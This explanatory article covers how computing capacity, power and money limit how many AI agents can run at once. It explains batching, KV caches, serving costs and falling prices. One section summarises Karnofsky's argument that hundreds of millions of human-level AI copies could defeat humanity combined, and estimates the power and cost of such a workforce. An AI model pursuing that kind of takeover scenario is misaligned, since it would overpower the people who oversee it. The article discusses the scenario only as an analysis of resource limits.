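# How energy and inference cost limit the number of AI agents that can run

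## What does it mean to scale AI by running more copies?

An AI system like the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude consists of a large file of numbers and the chips that do arithmetic on it. The file is easy to copy, but the chips are expensive, need a steady supply of electricity, and can each do only a limited amount of arithmetic per second. A company that wants more work from such a system can build a better model or run more copies of the one it has. The second approach is called replication, and hardware, power and money limit how far it can go.

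### Models, instances and agents

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that set how strongly each part of the calculation affects the next. Training finds good values for the weights by passing enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusting them a little at a time. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that a recent training run for a leading model took around 10^26 arithmetic operations, which companies spread over hundreds of thousands of chips.

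Inference means running the model after training to produce output. The weights no longer change. For each token, the chips fetch weights from memory and do about one multiplication and one addition with every weight that the token activates. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026, has 1.6 trillion weights and activates 49 billion of them for each token, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). One token therefore takes roughly 100 billion operations, before counting the extra work of looking back over earlier text. A thousand tokens take about 100 trillion, which matches the figure Ostrovsky gives for a chatbot's reply. On these numbers, a single training run takes as much arithmetic as a trillion replies, and the idea of scaling by copies is based on this difference.

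An instance is one running session of a model with its own context, the text it has read and written so far. Many instances can share one set of weights on the same chips. An agent is an instance that works through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and reading the results. Agents use much more energy than chatbots because they take in longer inputs, do more computing before they answer and write more. Concurrent agents are agents that run at the same time. Any count of them must include their speed, since the same chips can run a few agents quickly or many slowly.

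### Chips, watts and watt-hours

These chips are accelerators, processors specialised for the parallel arithmetic of AI. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's TPUs. An accelerator draws around 1,000 watts at full load, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware and spending. Nvidia's H100 cost $34,000 at its release in 2022. An accelerator's most expensive component is its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory in the same package that holds the model's weights and each instance's working memory.

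Power is the rate at which a device uses electricity, measured in watts, and energy is the total amount it uses over some period, measured in watt-hours. A 1,000-watt chip that runs for a day uses 24,000 watt-hours, a little less than the 29,000 that Ostrovsky says an average American household uses in a day. A reply from a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model.

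The energy to run a chip costs little compared with the hardware. At 15 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly the range of average US prices since 2000, a year of continuous running costs about $1,300 to $1,750 for the chip alone. Power is the harder constraint, because a site's grid connection and generators have a fixed maximum that all its running chips must share. Ostrovsky estimates that the chips account for less than half of an AI data centre's consumption, with cooling taking a significant share of the rest. A fair count of watts per agent therefore uses all-in power, the draw of the whole site. Worldwide, AI computing drew tens of gigawatts in mid-2026. A gigawatt is a billion watts, or about the average consumption of Seattle.

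### More capable, faster or more numerous

A developer with spare chips can train a more capable model, which may solve problems that no number of copies of the old one could. It can run the existing model faster, so that a long chain of steps finishes sooner. Or it can run more copies and take on more tasks at once. All of these uses draw on the same hardware. The vLLM developers (2026), whose program is widely used for serving models, measure the speed of agents and the number of agents separately. Cost efficiency determines how many agents can run at once on a fixed hardware budget, and latency (the waiting time at each step) determines how quickly each agent finishes its work.

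The number of instances trades off against their speed because of how chips serve a model. While the model writes, the chips spend much of their time moving weights out of memory, and weights that have been loaded can serve many instances as easily as one. Operators therefore group instances into a batch so that they share each reading of the weights. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion weights. For fairly short requests, the rack's total output in tokens per second rises until the batch reaches several hundred users. After that, total output stops rising and each additional user slows everyone down.

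Copying a trained model is easy compared with running it. Kimi K2.6's weights take up half a byte each, or 500 gigabytes in total, which fits on an ordinary disk and can be sent over a 10-gigabit-per-second link in under seven minutes. Anyone can download DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weights from Hugging Face. Chips that already hold a model's weights can run another instance without copying them again. Human expertise can't be copied this way, so each additional engineer takes as many years to train as the first.

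A model file does no work until it is run, though, and a running instance occupies accelerators for as long as it runs. It uses a share of their arithmetic and electricity, as well as memory for its KV cache, the stored record of its context, which it cannot share with other instances the way it shares the weights. Each additional instance needs more of these resources for every second it runs. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, though that sum covers training and research as well as serving customers.

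### Where the copying argument came from

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes, argues that AI systems with merely human ability would be worrying enough if there were very many of them. Most earlier writing on the risk of an AI takeover had assumed machines far smarter than people. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the post while co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, took his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that estimated AI's computing needs by comparison with biology. If the first human-level system takes 10^30 operations to train and 10^14 operations per second to run, the computing used to train it could run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. The same computing could run some 300 million copies for a year each, a workforce more than a thousand times the size of Google's or Intel's.

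The number of copies that can run at once depends on how long the training took, which the calculation does not specify. If the developer spread the 10^30 operations over a year, its chips could run about 300 million copies. If it finished in 100 days, it must have had nearly four times as many chips, which could run over a billion copies.

The best-known phrase for this idea comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagined millions of instances of one model, running on the resources used to train it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He based the number on the size of the computing clusters he expected by about 2027. Because each instance is also more capable than a Nobel laureate in most fields, the scenario combines all three ways of getting more from AI: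 more copies, faster copies and a more capable model. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei repeats the definition and asks the reader to imagine a country of 50 million such people. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) starts from the supply of chips instead of a training run, and estimates tens to hundreds of millions of agents for today's most capable models.

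The size of the training run gives a rough estimate of the hardware a developer owns. The estimate is probably too low, since companies use many times as much computing on experiments and abandoned models as on the final run. A larger problem is that the argument counts only arithmetic operations.

### The smallest of three quotients

Agents need computing, power and money together, and a surplus of one does not make up for a shortage of another. That gives a simple bound on the number of concurrent agents, N:

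**N ≤ min(C/c, P/p, B/b)**

The number of agents that can run at once is at most the smallest of C/c, P/p and B/b. C is the available computing capacity, and c is the amount one agent uses at the chosen speed. P is the power supply in watts, and p is the watts each agent needs, including overhead. B is the hourly budget, and b is the cost of running one agent for an hour. The number may be lower still if there isn't enough useful work for that many agents.

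The figures in this example are invented, to show the method:

| Resource | Total available | Needed per agent | Agents it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 1,000,000 tokens per second | 50 tokens per second | 20,000 |
| Power | 1.5 megawatts | 100 watts | 15,000 |
| Budget | $24,000 per hour | $2 per hour | 12,000 |

The company can run only 12,000 agents because its budget is the tightest limit, so adding chips would not help. If it raised the budget to $40,000 an hour, it could pay for 20,000 agents, but it would have only enough power for 15,000, and a quarter of its computing capacity would sit idle. Epoch AI describes the same problem at full scale, with expensive chips sitting in warehouses when the grid cannot power them.

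Changing what each agent needs, by contrast, can change all three quotients at once. If better software halves the computing, power and cost per agent, all three quotients double, and the original budget pays for 24,000 agents. If the company instead doubles each agent's speed, and this doubles everything the agent needs, the number drops to 6,000 and total output doesn't change. Real systems don't scale this neatly, because batching makes each agent's needs depend on how many others share its chips.

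Running Karnofsky's 300 million copies would take about 19 gigawatts of power and half a trillion dollars of construction and equipment. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that the computer OpenAI is to use at Stargate Abilene in Texas will perform about 2 × 10^21 operations per second. At 10^14 operations per second each, the copies would need about 16 such sites, each drawing 1.2 gigawatts and costing $32 billion. That is roughly 60 watts and $1,600 per copy. These per-copy figures are low, and they assume that the chips always run at their rated speed. When Epoch AI fitted its model to real inference runs, it found that chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed. Karnofsky's argument still holds, in that 19 gigawatts is on the scale of what AI already draws. But a developer that had finished training and owned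 every chip it needed would still have to find that power and keep paying for it.

The three quotients are related, because the cost of an agent includes its share of the chips and electricity. They are still worth separating, because even a buyer with enough money needs time to obtain more of either.

### What money can lift, and how soon

A company that runs short of chips can pay to rent existing accelerators that are being used for something else. This is possible because the leading laboratories do not use most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. A laboratory can outgrow the industry only by taking a larger share of the total, and once it holds most of the chips, it can grow no faster than chip production allows. Renting does not increase the world's total,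 because it only moves chips from one user to another. An August 2026 case study of Anthropic in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for the largest developers. A small firm with a fixed budget may still be limited by money.

More money can ease other limits, but only after a delay. Stargate Abilene needs about two years of construction and a few thousand workers. Buyers can shorten such waits. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was told that a 140-megawatt site would take two years, but got it running in 122 days by installing its own gas turbines. Chip production is harder to speed up because it depends on so few companies. TSMC alone fabricates nearly all the leading designs, mostly in Taiwan. Three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory, which was perhaps the tightest constraint on production in late 2025, and only the Dutch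 firm ASML builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Spending more on this supply chain in a given month mostly raises prices, but over a few years it pays for new factories. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months.

Money cannot remove physical limits. Amodei similarly says that many constraints that are hard in the short run soften with time, but physical laws do not. His examples include the speed of light and the minimum energy a computer must use to erase one bit of information. That minimum energy applies to every copy, but today's chips use far more. The speed of light hardly affects copies that work separately. Epoch AI estimates that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, whereas a model needs around ten seconds to write a thousand words. Even a data centre on the Moon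 would add only about two seconds. Operators can therefore run independent agents wherever power is available. The designer of a single machine cannot spread its parts out as freely, because they must stay synchronised.

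## What does one more running agent use?

The computing that one agent uses, the c in the bound above, depends on how many other agents share its chips, how much text is in its context, and how fast it has to write. An agent that has a rack of chips to itself uses the whole rack, while one that joins several hundred others may add almost nothing to the load.

### Reading the context and writing the reply

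Every request starts with prefill, in which the model processes its whole input, including the instructions, the conversation so far, and any files or tool results. The chips handle all the input tokens in parallel. In most of the model's layers, a calculation called attention relates each token to the tokens before it. Later tokens need some of the results, called keys and values, so the chips store these in the KV cache. Without the cache, they would have to process the entire context again for every new token.

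Next, during decode, the model generates its output one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chips read the weights and the instance's KV cache from high-bandwidth memory, compute every layer, and add the new token's keys and values to the cache.

In both phases, each token takes about two operations per active weight, plus attention work proportional to the context length. Every input token needs this extra work, so the attention work in prefill grows with the square of the context length.

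Chips can do arithmetic and move data at the same time, so a step takes roughly as long as the slower of the two:

**time per step = max(operations ÷ operations per second, bytes moved ÷ bytes per second)**

During prefill, the chips read the model's weights once to process thousands of input tokens, so the arithmetic takes longer than the reading. During decode, each reading produces only one token per instance, so the chips spend most of the step moving data while their arithmetic units sit idle. Batching uses this idle capacity to generate tokens for more instances from the same reading.

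*Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) uses the same formula to calculate how many instances can share a chip before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. For a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, this number, called the critical batch, is the bytes per weight times the chip's operations per second, divided by twice its memory bandwidth. It is about 300 instances for an H100 with two-byte weights, which performs about 10^15 operations per second and reads 3.3 terabytes per second. The size of the model cancels out, because a larger model takes proportionately longer both to read and to compute.

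### A rack shared by several hundred instances

Epoch AI's model of Kimi K2.6 applies these formulas to Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 NVL72 rack, which has 13.4 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory. Kimi K2.6 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it activates only 32 billion of its trillion weights for each token. The example assumes requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output.

The rack can read 576 terabytes per second, so one pass over the 500 gigabytes of weights takes about 0.9 milliseconds. Writing 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 passes, or 869 milliseconds, however many instances share them. Each instance also needs its own KV cache of about 280 megabytes read for every token, which adds half a millisecond over the whole reply. Its arithmetic takes about 1 millisecond for prefill and half a millisecond for decode.

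Operators can overlap the two phases with a technique called chunked prefill. They cut the next batch's prefill into pieces and run these on the arithmetic units that decode leaves idle. A batch of n instances then takes

**max(869 + 0.5n, 1.5n) milliseconds**

which gives these speeds:

| Instances in the batch | Time for 1,000 tokens each | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, whole rack |
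|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 s | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 0.92 s | 1,090 | 109,000 |
| 870 | 1.3 s | 770 | 667,000 |
| 1,740 | 2.6 s | 380 | 667,000 |

Running the first instance requires reading all the model's weights. A second instance in the same batch shares that read, so it adds half a millisecond to a job of 869 milliseconds, less than 0.1%. Each further instance adds equally little time until the batch reaches about 870 instances, when the arithmetic units have no idle time left and total output stops rising.

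The table overstates what an instance running alone uses, because a very small batch doesn't need all the weights of a mixture-of-experts model. Up to about 100 instances, each added instance is likely to need weights that the others were not using, so the chips must read more weights.

### What real systems achieve

No rack runs at its rated speed. The earlier efficiencies, 65% for arithmetic and 30% for memory bandwidth, come from fitting the model to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture. The fit also adds 5 milliseconds to every step for communication between chips, scheduling and similar delays. This delay alone limits an instance to 200 tokens per second if each step yields one token, far below the 1,150 in the table. The delay is the same for any batch size, so sharing is even more worthwhile.

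The low figure for bandwidth is plausible. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured single instances of models with 7 to 8 billion weights and found that an H100 reached 27% of its peak bandwidth, while an L4 reached about 81%. The H100's peak bandwidth is eleven times the L4's, but it achieved less than four times as much in use. Epoch AI attributes part of its 30% to traffic between chips, but models this small fit on one chip, so such traffic doesn't explain the H100's result. Faster memory seems to be harder to use fully, and a chip with twice the bandwidth may not serve twice as many agents. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore compares chips by their memory and their links to other chips as well as by arithmetic.

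These corrections lower the estimate for a GB200 rack from 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000. The estimate is still an extrapolation, because the largest test runs used systems much smaller than a full rack.

Epoch AI then applies the model to all the GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. These 3.4 million chips made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing supply. Dividing the totals among their 48,000 racks gives the share of an average rack that one instance uses at 35 tokens per second, the slowest speed the estimate treats as acceptable:

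| Tokens of input | Output tokens per second, all racks | Output tokens per second, average rack | Share of a rack per instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 420,000 | 1/12,000 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 125,000 | 1/3,600 |
| 128,000 | 0.5 billion | 10,400 | 1/300 |

A context 16 times as long makes an instance 40 times as expensive, mostly because of attention during prefill. At rated speed, the rack takes about 0.7 milliseconds to pass 8,000 input tokens through the weights and about 0.3 milliseconds to compute attention. With 128,000 tokens, the weights take about 11 milliseconds and attention takes nearly 80. The additional arithmetic also uses up the idle capacity at a smaller batch size, so at 25,000 tokens total output stops rising at a batch of about 130 instead of 870.

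### When the caches outgrow the weights

Long contexts also require large KV caches, which instances can't share as they share weights. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a bigger batch therefore doesn't relieve the memory traffic of attention. Erdil's example is Mistral Large 2, a dense model whose weights take up 244 gigabytes and whose cache needs about 360 kilobytes per token. At 100,000 tokens, each instance has a 36-gigabyte cache that the chips must read for every token they generate for it. Once more than seven instances share the weights, the chips spend longer reading caches than weights, and adding another instance takes significant extra chip time.

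Developers can design models to avoid much of this. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V3 use multi-head latent attention, which stores a compressed version of the keys and values. Kimi K2.6's cache takes about 35 kilobytes per token, a tenth of Mistral's. The compression requires extra arithmetic, so arithmetic can become the bottleneck for such models at contexts as short as 10,000 tokens.

The caches must also fit in memory. With 128,000 tokens of context each, a GB200 rack has room for about 2,900 instances of Kimi K2.6 but fewer than 300 of Mistral Large 2. Zhao and Liu (2026), in *Heterogeneous Computing*, argue that the usual analysis of arithmetic and bandwidth leaves out this limit. When memory is full, the operator can't enlarge the batch, and the chips may use little of their arithmetic capacity or bandwidth. A coding agent's context can quickly reach 300,000 tokens and sometimes passes a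 million. An operator who adds chips to make room for these caches also pays for arithmetic units that will be mostly idle.

Erdil concludes the opposite, that memory capacity seldom limits efficient serving on Nvidia's hardware. An H100 takes 24 milliseconds to read all 80 gigabytes of its memory. If every byte in memory has to be read for every token, a chip with full memory can't give each instance more than 41 tokens per second. To go faster, an operator has to leave some of the memory empty, so more capacity wouldn't help. The argument holds for instances that are always writing, but agents spend part of their time waiting for tools, when their caches take up memory without using bandwidth.

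### What coding agents send to the chips

SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, recorded its staff's work with coding agents to find out what traffic the agents generate. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) describe the benchmark they built from 393 of these sessions, all with Anthropic's Claude Code. The benchmark preserves the length and timing of each request but replaces the text with synthetic tokens. It measures how well a system serves agents, not whether they do their tasks correctly.

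The median request has 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output, a ratio of 320 to 1. Epoch AI's longest case reaches only 128 to 1. Between requests, the agent typically spends 3.84 seconds running a tool, though about a tenth of the gaps last more than a minute. In 44% of sessions, the agent starts subagents, which work on part of the task in a fresh context. These sessions start a median of four subagents, and a typical subagent runs for a little over two minutes. Because one agent can temporarily run as several instances, a test with 50 agents may have more than 50 requests in progress.

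These are heavy users at a single company. According to SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference*, the published sessions all have at least 20 requests, which leaves out short jobs. Claude Code also adds a lot of its own material to the context. Quilici and colleagues still consider the data fairly representative, because so much of the world's agentic coding is done with Claude Code.

### Keeping the cache between steps

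Most of the input in an agent's request repeats the previous request, with the latest output and tool result added at the end. A server that has kept the KV cache only needs to process the new part. In AgentX, more than 95% of the input is already in the cache on well-configured systems. Without the cache, an agent would have to prefill 142,000 tokens to write 444, which would be extremely expensive.

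When most of a request's input is already cached, the limit shifts from arithmetic to memory reads. On Epoch AI's assumptions, prefill for a request with 128,000 tokens of input takes about 90 milliseconds of a rack's arithmetic. If 95% of the input is cached, this drops to about 5 milliseconds, less than the 8 milliseconds the rack needs to read the instance's cache while it writes 1,000 tokens. Epoch AI treats every request as new, so its total of 0.5 billion tokens per second is probably too low, perhaps by several times, for agents that keep returning to the same context.

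Keeping the cache saves arithmetic but takes up memory while the agent waits. At 35 tokens per second, an agent needs about 13 seconds to write 444 tokens, so with a typical tool call of about 4 seconds it spends nearly a quarter of its time waiting. At 100 tokens per second, it would spend almost half its time waiting.

In the AgentX tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a server with eight B300 chips had room for 43 million cached tokens. When it served 384 sessions, 91% of the input was already in its high-bandwidth memory. A server with eight B200 chips had room for 22 million tokens, and at 196 sessions only 73% of the input was already in memory. Each server had room for about 112,000 tokens per session at those loads. The B300 has only 50% more memory than the B200 but twice the room for caches, because the model's weights take up the same amount of space on both.

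Caches that don't fit can be moved to the server's ordinary memory, which is slower and cheaper. This is usually better than discarding them. With AMD's serving software, ATOM, reloading the cache for 32,000 tokens takes about 0.32 seconds, whereas recomputing it takes about 2.5 seconds. How much computing an agent uses also depends heavily on such software. On one AgentX test, an earlier version of ATOM found only 5.6% of the input in its cache. Changing which parts of the cache it kept raised this to 96%.

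### Separate chips for prefill and decode

Agents make it harder to run prefill and decode on the same chips. When a subagent starts with a new context, or a server has lost an old cache, the chips have to run a long prefill, which can delay every instance that is already writing. In one AgentX test, developers made the server run some decode steps between prefills. Output rose by 141%, but the median wait for the first token increased from 36.5 to 59 seconds.

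Operators can instead assign the phases to different chips. One group reads the input (prefill) and sends the finished KV cache to another group, which writes the output (decode). Each group can then use a batch size that suits its phase, and eventually its own type of chip, since prefill mainly needs arithmetic and decode mainly needs memory. Zhao and Liu think this should be the default.

The AgentX results are more mixed. Nvidia's most competitive systems for DeepSeek-V4-Pro split the phases, but a split configuration of AMD's MI355X chips gained only slightly under heavy load and did worse when fast responses mattered. Moving the caches is also difficult. In a test of another model, MiniMax-M3, the slowest 1% of transfers took almost 27 seconds. Developers cut this to an eighth of a second by combining thousands of small pieces into larger ones.

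### Fast agents or many agents

Running more agents on the same chips makes each one slower. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports two results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks, which the industry consortium MLCommons published in November. With five requests at a time, the system generated 161 tokens per second for each, or 804 in total. With 1,536 requests at a time, it generated 48,929 tokens per second in total but only 32 for each. Total output was 61 times as high, but each request ran at a fifth of the speed. The 90th-percentile wait for the first token rose from 0.2 seconds to 9 seconds.

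According to NVIDIA, the AA-AgentPerf benchmark counts how many agents a system can serve at speeds of 30, 100 and 300 tokens per second. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) reports the results as agents per megawatt.

To make an agent faster, an operator can reduce the batch or spread the model over more chips, so that each chip has fewer weights to read. But the chips must combine their partial results several times in every layer, and this takes longer as their number grows. In Erdil's simplified model, the time per token at the critical batch is

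**layers × exchanges per layer × 2 microseconds × (√chips − 1) + bytes of weights ÷ (chips × bandwidth per chip)**

Llama 3 70B, a dense model from Meta, has 80 layers, each with four exchanges between chips. It runs fastest on 26 H100s, at about 234 tokens per second, with each token taking 2.6 milliseconds for exchanges and 1.6 for reading weights. With four times as many chips, reading would take only 0.4 milliseconds, but the exchanges would take almost 6, and the speed would fall to about 160 tokens per second. When the number of chips is chosen for speed, doubling each chip's memory bandwidth reduces the time per token by only about 20%.

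*Efficient LLM Inference* (Kozyrakis, 2025) also finds that each exchange between chips must take only about a microsecond, or extra memory bandwidth is wasted. Hardware that achieved this could give one user more than 2,000 tokens per second, but 10,000 would require smaller models, shorter contexts or better algorithms.

Running agents near the maximum speed greatly reduces how many can run on the same chips. In Erdil's full model, DeepSeek-V3 reaches at most 215 tokens per second, with 14 H100s serving a single user. A more efficient setup serves 247 users on 54 chips at 116 tokens per second each. At that ratio of users to chips, 14 chips would serve 64 users, each at a little over half the maximum speed.

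Speculative decoding eases this trade-off. A small, fast draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping those before the first one it rejects. The rule for accepting guesses leaves the statistics of the large model's output unchanged. If each guess has an 80% chance of being accepted and the draft model makes five at a time, a pass yields (1 − 0.8^5) ÷ (1 − 0.8), or about 3.4 tokens on average. Erdil estimates that this raises the speed of Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens per second and the cost per token by about 12%.

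Epoch AI estimates that the best current versions of speculative decoding triple a rack's decode output but raise its overall output by only a factor of 1.6 to 2, because prefill gets no faster. The gain depends on idle arithmetic units, because the large model does extra work to check several guesses at once. A rack already running enough instances to keep those units busy gains nothing.

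## What does an agent cost to run, and is it getting cheaper?

The budget term in the bound, B/b, needs a figure for b, the cost of running one agent for an hour. Most of that cost is rent for chips:

**b = hourly rent of the chips ÷ (agents they can run at once × share of that capacity in use)**

The calculations here assume a rent of $4 an hour for a GB200 chip, a round figure chosen to show the method. For comparison, the H100's release price spread over four years comes to about $1 an hour, before electricity, networking, buildings, finance and staff. At $4 per chip, a 72-chip rack rents for $288 an hour. Epoch AI's estimates for Kimi K2.6 at 35 tokens per second then give these costs:

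| Tokens of input per 1,000 of output | Instances per rack | Cost per instance-hour, rack full | Cost per instance-hour, rack half used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 12,000 | 2.4 cents | 4.8 cents |
| 25,000 | 3,600 | 8 cents | 16 cents |
| 128,000 | 300 | 96 cents | $1.92 |

The last column matters because a provider needs enough chips for its busiest hour, and some sit idle the rest of the time.

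The cost in the bottom row is too high for most agents, because they reuse cached input. The AgentX tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro are closer to real use. If each chip also rented for $4 an hour, eight B300 chips running 384 sessions would cost about 8 cents per session per hour, and eight B200 chips running 196 sessions would cost about 16 cents. These are rough figures, because the session counts don't show how fast each agent ran.

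Agents that use the most capable closed models need far more hardware. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that the AI chips shipped from 2025 to 2027 could run 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek-V4-Pro but only 30 to 60 million on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. An agent on Fable 5 would therefore need roughly 30 to 60 times as much hardware. Multiplying the 8 to 16 cents by that ratio gives about $2.60 to $10 an hour.

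When a machine runs only one agent, its cost can't be split among several. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (Li, Gunawardena and Li, 2026) studies agents that design and test power converters on an organisation's own hardware. Each time such an agent starts a simulation, the chip sits idle for seconds or minutes while the owner still pays for it.

### From cost to list price

Developers who use a model through its programming interface (API) pay by the token. Output costs more than input, and cached input costs less than new input. Suppose, again using invented prices, that a million tokens cost $5 as new input, 50 cents as cached input and $25 as output. An agent that kept repeating AgentX's median request, writing 35 tokens per second and making a typical tool call after each reply, would make about 218 requests an hour. In that hour it would send 31 million tokens and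 write 97,000. The hourly bill would be $157 if all the input were new and $25 if 95% of it were cached, with output accounting for only $2.40 in either case.

Real list prices also seem to be well above the cost of the chips. CodeSOTA's *The subscription giveaway proves the token margin* (2026) cites a June 2026 experiment by SemiAnalysis, which found that a ChatGPT Pro subscriber paying $200 a month could use tokens worth about $14,000 at list price before reaching the plan's limits. Averaged over every hour of the month, the tokens are worth $19 an hour and the subscription costs 27 cents. The experiment doesn't prove CodeSOTA's conclusion that the list price is almost entirely margin, because OpenAI can lose money on its heaviest subscribers as long as most people use much less than their plan allows.

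A more cautious estimate comes from company accounts. Stewart puts Anthropic's revenue at $65 billion a year, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at an annual rate of close to $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is about 60 cents for each dollar of revenue. Only part of it goes to serving customers, so serving must cost less than 60 cents per dollar of revenue. The remaining revenue covers research, staff and any profit.

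Sellers of open-weight models have less room for such a margin. Any company with enough chips can serve Kimi K2.6 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro without having paid to train it, so competition should push the price towards the cost of the hardware. On the assumptions in the table above, processing a million Kimi K2.6 tokens, input and output combined, costs 2 to 6 cents on a fully used rack. At half use, the cost would double. The seller's price also has to cover staff, networking to customers and profit.

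### The falling price of a fixed level of performance

Buyers who don't need the newest model can get the same performance for much less each year. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report written with Luke Emberson for Epoch AI, tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill since 2023. It compares different models, and also different reasoning settings and token budgets for the same model. The cost of a fixed score fell by about 47% a quarter, which leaves 0.53^4, or about 8%, of the original cost after a year, a 13-fold fall.

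Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, track the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could do it for $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for $0.0004 per question, about 725 times less. This drop was unusually large. At the average rate, the price would have fallen less than 50-fold in that time. Prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new, by about 75-fold a year, but two years later the rate is down to 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the early drop is so fast because the first company to reach a new level can charge a premium until competitors catch up.

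Costs also fell faster for mathematics (16- to 19-fold a year) than for game puzzles (7- to 10-fold). TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that costs on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026. A buyer waiting for a particular ability to become affordable may therefore see little change for a year.

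Benchmark scores can also mislead. If exam questions have leaked into a cheap model's training data, it may match an older model on the exam but do worse at real work. A reader of Roodman and Bye's summary also objected that AI companies can sell at a loss while investors cover the difference, so some of the fall in price may not reflect cheaper technology.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower decline across the whole market. Zhu combined 21,024 list prices with a capability scale estimated from 4,605 benchmark scores, and calculated that the price per token for a given capability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (95% confidence interval roughly 10% to 59%). The prices of individual models hardly changed. Almost all of the decline came from new models that entered the market at about the same price as the weaker ones they replaced. Half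 of the decline happened in February and September 2025, and there was none from January to July 2026.

| What the buyer pays for | Fall in cost per year |
|---|---|
| A fixed benchmark score, by the cheapest route (Roodman) | 92% |
| A token at constant capability, across the market (Zhu) | about 40% |
| A token from the same model as before (Zhu) | about 7% |
| A unit of chip performance (Epoch AI) | 33% |

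The last row comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, which finds that chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Better hardware therefore explains about a 1.5-fold fall in cost each year. The rest of the 13-fold fall, a factor of nearly nine, must come from other causes, such as smaller models, better software, shorter answers and thinner margins.

Much of the difference between Roodman's result and Zhu's probably comes from how many tokens an answer takes. In Zhu's data, even the lowest token price among models above a fixed level of capability fell by only 37% to 57% a year. Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task but could not establish any decline. That doesn't refute Roodman's result, because Zhu's token counts all date from the summer of 2026 and cover only 14 of the 87 models that were ever the cheapest way to reach some score. CatalystNeuro's *What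 Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a company blog post from August 2026, also supports a fast fall in cost per task. It uses cost measurements by Artificial Analysis and finds that a given level of capability cost about a thirtieth as much per task as a year earlier.

### Why the bill for a task can still rise

When models improve, most buyers give them longer tasks, which take more tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that over the seven years to 2025, the number of tokens leading systems generated per task grew about 100,000-fold, while the models became 4,000 times larger.

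Input grows even faster than output, because an agent sends its whole context to the model again at every turn. Suppose the context starts with s tokens and each turn adds d more, from the model's output and the tool's reply. Over n turns, the total input is

**n × s + d × n(n − 1) ÷ 2**

For long tasks the second part dominates, and it grows with the square of the number of turns. The table below uses a starting context of 20,000 tokens, 2,000 new tokens per turn and the invented prices from above:

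| Turns | Total input tokens | Input cost without caching | Input cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 290,000 | $1.45 | $0.32 |
| 50 | 3.45 million | $17.25 | $2.26 |
| 100 | 11.9 million | $59.50 | $6.93 |
| 200 | 43.8 million | $219 | $23.78 |

With caching, each token costs full price the first time the agent sends it and a tenth of that each time it is sent again. At 200 turns, this cuts the bill by a factor of nine. The bill still grows faster than the number of turns. Doubling the turns from 100 to 200 makes the cached bill 3.4 times as high.

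Splitting the work also reduces token use. Two agents that each start with a fresh context and take 50 turns send 6.9 million tokens in total, compared with 11.9 million for one agent that takes 100 turns. This works only if neither agent needs much of what the other has read.

Li and colleagues consider caching a requirement for running agents at all. For customers, the cost of a long task depends heavily on the provider's discount for cached input.

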